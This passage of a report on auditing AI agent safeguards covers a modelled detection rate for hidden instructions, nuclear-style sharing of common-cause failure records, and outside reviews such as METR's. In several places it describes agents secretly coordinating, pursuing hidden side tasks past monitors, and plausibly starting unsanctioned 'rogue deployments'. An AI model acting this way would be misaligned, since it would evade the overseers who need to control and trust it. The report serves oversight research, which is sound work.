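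| 3. Shared components | Compares the models, tools and settings in use | Check the identifiers that the running systems report |
| 4. Evidence | Grades each record and states what it covers | Grade a sample of the records again |
| 5. Tests | Runs failure and attack scenarios from a sufficiently different system | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| 6. Decision | Has a named person sign the opinion | Confirm that this person could have refused |
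| 7. Report | Publishes the opinion, all three grades and the lowest one | Trace the conclusions back to the records |

The removal tests would fit into the fifth step. AI systems may help gather evidence, but a person has to issue the opinion. If the auditor has measured her own performance, the report should state which faults her methods can detect and how often they raise false alarms.

A record can be protected from tampering and still be misleading. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe 298 web pages whose contents had changed, 294 of which had kept the same length. A check that compared only lengths would have missed those 294. They therefore want each record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out. In the coding company's case, a record might show that the auditor sent 600 deletion commands and that 12 timed out.

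### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model to compare kinds of audit. Their example is an agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. In a conventional internal audit, another team in the same company uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In the mathematical model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect.

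This figure is calculated from assumed parameters, not measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. When they vary the shared portion and the reporting rate, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would discover themselves, so it is a poor guide to what a real audit department would find.

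The 5.9% applies to two kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore a problem, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The audit finds no faults of the other two kinds, which are agents that secretly coordinate and an operator who rewrites the log. The model assumes that ordinary provider logs can't reveal either of these.

The comparisons between audits are more useful than the individual figures. An outside firm that uses the same model family and tamper-evident logs finds 8.9% of the hidden instructions. An internal team that uses models from different vendors, a rule-based check and the most secure records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption. This suggests that a company may gain more by changing the auditor's model than by changing who pays the auditor, though how much more depends on the assumptions.

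The model also shows that a single overall grade can hide large differences between audits. Audits with an overall grade of 1 have detection rates from 0% to 51.6% for the fault they are worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades. They treat their suggested minimum grades for risky systems as placeholders until someone tests the protocol on real agents.

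### Sharing records of rare failures

An auditor can remove only the components on her list, and one company's experience may not include many of the ways safeguards fail together. Nuclear regulators have the same problem. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of similar parts in a plant has an actual or potential common-cause failure about once every hundred years.

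Several countries started the exchange in 1994 to pool their records. The nine countries that now take part have 202 reactor units, almost half the world's total. The database contains 2,197 events, and in 173 of them every redundant part failed at once. The most common cause of these complete failures was human action during design or operation, rather than faulty manufacturing. Chatri and colleagues say that nobody could have established this without combining data from many sources.

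They also describe an analysis of 142 events that involved weaknesses in safety culture. Staff actions and inadequate procedures caused about 77% of them. The same people often follow the same procedure on every redundant part, so one mistake can affect all the parts. An AI company therefore has reason to take the rows for the deletion policy and the platform engineer as seriously as the row for the base model.

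Countries gain access to each other's records by submitting complete records of their own, however few reactors they have. For example, a country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see the other members' diesel generator records for the same years. A legal agreement protects the data, while the project publishes its general findings. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement more readily than full publication, since their records could reveal how to defeat a safeguard.

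The United States also has its own database, and NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) explains how analysts fill it in. An event qualifies if at least two parts fail, are degraded or have a fault that would have made them fail when needed. The failures must have a single shared cause, happen close enough together to threaten the job the parts do and lie within the defined boundary of the component. An AI database could use much the same fields:

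| Nuclear record | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The group of parts and how long someone observed it | The set of safeguards, the hazard and the number of commands they checked |
| How badly each part failed | Whether each safeguard was out of action, or working and wrong |
| The cause | For example, an update, an edited setting or a mistaken policy |
| The coupling factor, which exposed several parts to that cause | The model, vendor, credential or person that the safeguards shared |
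| The timing of the failures | When each safeguard failed and when someone noticed |
| The defence that could have prevented the event | The check or separation that was missing |
| Independent failures | Failures that disabled only one safeguard |

Without the last row, which is easy to leave out, the database would show how safeguards fail together but not how often. If it held 100 failures in pairs of monitors, and eight had disabled both, an analyst could estimate that when one monitor fails, the same cause has disabled the other about 8% of the time.

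An AI database should also record which model version actually answered and include near misses, such as a monitor that would have approved any command but received no dangerous ones. If companies recorded their vendors too, it would be easier to spot a test supplier behind accidents at several developers.

AI companies could collect such records faster than nuclear plants do, because they run many more deployments. But companies often replace a model within months, while a pump design may stay in service for decades. The nuclear exchange typically takes up to two years to agree on how to record a new type of part and start sharing data, then another two to four years to publish a report. Findings about shared credentials or careless updates would probably still be useful by then, but findings about one model's blind spots might not be.

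New technology also starts with very little data. The nuclear database contains only ten failures of digital control systems, so its members are using them to learn how such systems fail and are not trying to estimate how often.

### What outside reviewers have tested

Outside review of AI companies was still at an early stage in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Miles Brundage wrote with more than 30 other researchers and governance experts, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) quotes Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

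*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors get deep, secure access to non-public information and examine both the products companies sell and how they use AI internally. It describes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings, and recommends the lowest as a baseline for advanced AI in general.

The broadest review so far is the research organisation METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its reviewers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. They studied the models' capabilities and alignment, and how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to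 start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor model reviewed an agent's actions to detect whether the agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was compared with the agent. METR has also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

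The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urges OpenAI to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and externally enforceable, which would give an auditor a limit to test against.

These accounts do not show whether any outside reviewer has removed a safeguard from a company's deployment and measured what got past the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description of industry practice includes attacks by outside specialists, but not the removal of each safeguard in turn. Cybersecurity testers have switched off production safeguards, but they did so to measure what the models could do. Alotaibi and Ahmed came closer when they tested six safeguards without the strongest one, but they used small research models rather than a company's live system.

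The Forum says that many developers already give testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, sometimes including the model's internal parameters, so that risk estimates are cautious. Developers could extend this practice by letting testers switch off one safeguard at a time. In existing tests of a monitor, each time reviewers get a harmful action past it, they could also let the action continue in an isolated copy of the system and record whether anything else stops it.
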